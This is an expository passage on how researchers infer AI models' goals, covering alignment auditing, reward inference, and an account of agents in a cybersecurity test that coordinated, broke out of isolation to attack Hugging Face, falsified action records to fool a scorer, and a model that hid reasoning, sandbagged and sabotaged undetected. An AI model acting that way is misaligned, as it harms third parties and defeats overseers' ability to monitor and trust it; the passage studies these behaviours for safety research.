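Investigators can still test a guess by using it to predict new behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), one language model reads ten decisions by the model under audit, along with the output of an internal tool, and proposes a rule the audited model may follow. Another language model uses that rule to predict the decisions in 90 new cases. Nobody needs to know the true rule to score these predictions, so the test could also work for unplanned behaviour, although different rules may predict the same 90 decisions.

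False alarms also matter more when nobody knows whether there is anything to find. Ten guesses per run would be too many for a real audit if nine were false. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested for false alarms by including two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and two harmless models are a small sample.

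There is some direct evidence that the methods carry over. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also found that some conversations with Claude 4, one of the company's commercial models, drift into spiritual themes, a tendency nobody had planted. Finding this pattern of behaviour doesn't establish that the model has a goal of discussing spirituality.

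### Recovering a reward from a model's answers

Inverse reinforcement learning is a more mathematical approach that estimates a reward from behaviour. Language models are convenient for testing it because researchers can choose the training reward and compare the estimate with it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this with two small models (70 million and 410 million parameters) that they had trained to produce less toxic text.

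The method compares clean text, which stands for the model's behaviour after training, with toxic text, which stands for its behaviour before. The original model turns each text into a list of numbers, h, and the estimated reward is a weighted sum of them:

reward(text) = w · h(text) + b

The program adjusts the weights w and the constant b to increase x, the clean text's reward minus the toxic text's. It minimises a loss of −x when the clean text has the higher reward and −2x when the toxic text does, so mistakes count twice as much. If the clean text's reward is higher by 3, the loss is −3, and if the toxic text's is higher by 3, the loss is 6.

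The estimated rewards separated toxic from clean sentences with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues then used the estimated rewards to train new models, whose output was about as clean as that of the models trained with the original reward.

This is weaker evidence of discovery than the accuracy suggests. In the main experiment, the sentences came from a dataset that already labelled them as toxic or clean, so the program didn't have to discover that the training was about toxicity. The estimates also matched the labels slightly better than the original reward did, so they can't have been exact copies of it. In a simpler demonstration, where the estimated and original rewards ranked individual sentences, the rank correlation was only 0.40. If there are no ties, they agreed on the order of about 70% of pairs.

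The ambiguity that affects inferred rewards for mice appears here too. The program produced 60 reward functions in the course of one fitting, and the researchers show eight that performed similarly well but used different scales. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded clean ones. The following invented rewards show why this could matter:

| | Toxic reply | Bland reply | Warm reply |
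|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | −10 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward B | −1 | 0 | 10 |

Both rewards rank the toxic reply last. Suppose a model can either give a bland reply or attempt a warm one, which turns out toxic 30% of the time. Under reward A, the attempt has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the model should give the bland reply. Under reward B, the expected reward is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7, so the model should attempt the warm one.

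Joselowitz and colleagues regard the variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the reward function that suits the task. That is reasonable if the aim is to train another model, but it leaves eight different answers to the question of what the first model's training rewarded.

*IR³* (2026), which aims to detect reward hacking, compares how likely a model is to give an answer before and after RLHF. In its simplest form, the idea is

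reward(answer) = log[P(answer) after training / P(answer) before training] + constant

If training raises the probability of an apology from 10% to 30%, the apology gets log 3 = 1.10, while all the other answers together fall from 90% to 70% and get log(0.7/0.9) = −0.25. The worm studies used a similar comparison, but it relied on an assumption about how a worm would move if it had no preference, whereas researchers can measure a language model's probabilities before training.

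The method still assumes that every change in behaviour reflects a reward. Applying the formula to the model that Barzdukas and colleagues trained would produce a reward for refusing questions labelled B, although the training never rewarded refusals. The inferred reward might describe the model's tendencies correctly, but it would be wrong about what the training rewarded.

Several reward functions can lead to the same answers, so *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a probability for each plausible one instead of choosing one. An auditor who sees a wide spread knows that the answers aren't enough to identify the reward function. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow the spread by giving failures a special role in the estimate.

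### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, an unplanned incident raised a question about AI agents' motives that investigators could not answer by checking a planted objective. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to obtain a secret string, the "flag", from a program by exploiting one specified weakness. In an estimated 30–40% of the programs, agents cannot obtain the flag through that weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

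Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the attack seemed mainly intended to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their *chains of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts.

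The sequence of events is good evidence for this conclusion. Within hours of setting up their message board, and two days before the attack, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. Many were confident that their own task was impossible, in which case there was no legitimate solution to steal. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so to get a pass they needed to know how to make the flag look legitimate.

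The agents wrongly believed that the scorer read transcripts. OpenAI's scorer did not, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. An observer who assumed that the agents' beliefs were accurate, as economists often do with taxi drivers, would have struggled to explain why agents that wanted to pass did not just submit their flags. Explaining their behaviour requires knowing about the false belief, which appeared in their chains of thought.

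The investigators also had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
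| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the most common reasons, so these totals hardly distinguish between them. In the analysis, the main reason was understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues note that even this distinction was often unclear, because an agent might want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer.

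The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The AI agents that made them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found its analysis often unreliable and inclined to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions, though all the examples they found were small tests. The argument from the sequence of events depends less on these classifications, so it is the better reason to accept the conclusion.

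### Other explanations of the attack

OpenAI's report describes the motive more broadly. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%, which suggests that the agents were highly motivated to solve these tasks. Fortune describes the behaviour as an extended form of reward hacking. In a comment on Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators wrote about the incident, a reader suggested more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task.

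These explanations are compatible with METR's, because an agent may want to learn about the scorer as a means to something else. An agent that wants a pass has a reason to study the scorer, and so does an agent that wants to complete its task and treats a pass as proof that it has. An experimenter could distinguish these goals by convincing new agents that the scorer never reads transcripts. Agents that wanted a pass should then submit the flag and stop, agents interested in the scorer itself should keep studying it, and agents that wanted to solve the task as instructed should keep looking for a legitimate solution. The investigators could not do any such experiment because they could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents.

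One agent did provide something similar by accident. It had assigned hundreds of jobs to other agents, and it hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs under test. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it then seems to have lost interest in the attack. This suggests the attack was a means to an end for it, like the key in the maze with a locked door. But this was only one agent, and others continued the attack.

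A desire to pass their own tasks does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, to gather information for the others. Several of these agents thought they would fail anyway, because they had already seen the flag in a way they believed the scorer would reject, so they may have felt they had little to lose. Yet many agents shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and some wrote that they were doing so to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration. They may therefore have valued the group's success, or learned to do what other agents asked.

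OpenAI has since tested whether a newer model behaves in the same way, by giving models difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and that the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Training can evidently change the behaviour, but the result doesn't show which goal produced it in the earlier model.

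### Written reasoning and self-reports as evidence

An experimenter can't ask a rat why it presses a lever, but can ask a taxi driver why she went home after earning $240. If she says she was tired, she may be right, or she may be giving a respectable reason for a habit she has never thought about. Her answer is still useful because the experimenter can check it against her trip records. If tiredness is the reason, she should stop after about the same number of hours on a slow day.

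A language model's report about itself also needs checking against behaviour, and there is less reason to trust it at the start. Armstrong warned that people's theory of mind may not fit a machine, and developers can train the reports directly. The models in AuditBench often confessed to their planted behaviours at first, but after more training they rarely confessed, even though they still showed the behaviours. A denial may therefore only mean that training discouraged confessions. Confessions can also mislead. The tool intended to make the models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have.

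A chain of thought has some advantages over an answer to a question. The model writes it before acting, so a reader can check whether the action follows from the reasoning. One agent in the ExploitGym test had prepared a script that might reveal more about the scorer after the agent submitted its work. It then reasoned that the script had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining its submission and less than a 5% chance of helping, and it deleted the script minutes before submitting. The goal of passing controlled the agent's actions and combined with new estimates of risk, as *The syntax and semantics of goals* requires of a represented goal. Investigators have no comparable record of what the taxi driver was thinking at the kerb.

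Written reasoning may still leave out what determined an action. In the Hugging Face case, there is some reason to think the agents' reasoning was fairly candid. At least 20% of the agents clearly wanted to falsify the record of their actions to fool the scorer. They did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. They also wrote down things that counted against them. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

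OpenAI says it found in earlier tests, across 24 environments, that monitoring a model's reasoning is far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. In 2025, several of its researchers co-authored a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. A model that learns to control what it writes in its reasoning can leave out evidence of its goals.

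OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's score for this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, according to the news site Forkast. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

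This makes an agent's silence about a motive weaker evidence that it doesn't have one. Suppose one agent in ten has a hidden motive, agents with the motive mention it 90% of the time, and the others never do. By Bayes' rule, an agent that doesn't mention the motive has a 1.1% chance of having it. If agents with the motive mention it only half the time, the chance rises to 5.3%. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans, and the same result from a model like Astra would be less reassuring.

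OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that it has seen no evidence of secret messages within ordinary text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if the monitors that raise the flags depend partly on written reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. The test in which Astra never went beyond the authorised target is better evidence of how it behaves, provided that the testers judged Astra by its actions.

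OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Tools that examine a model's internals are the obvious candidates, but in AuditBench they helped least with the models trained most strongly not to confess.
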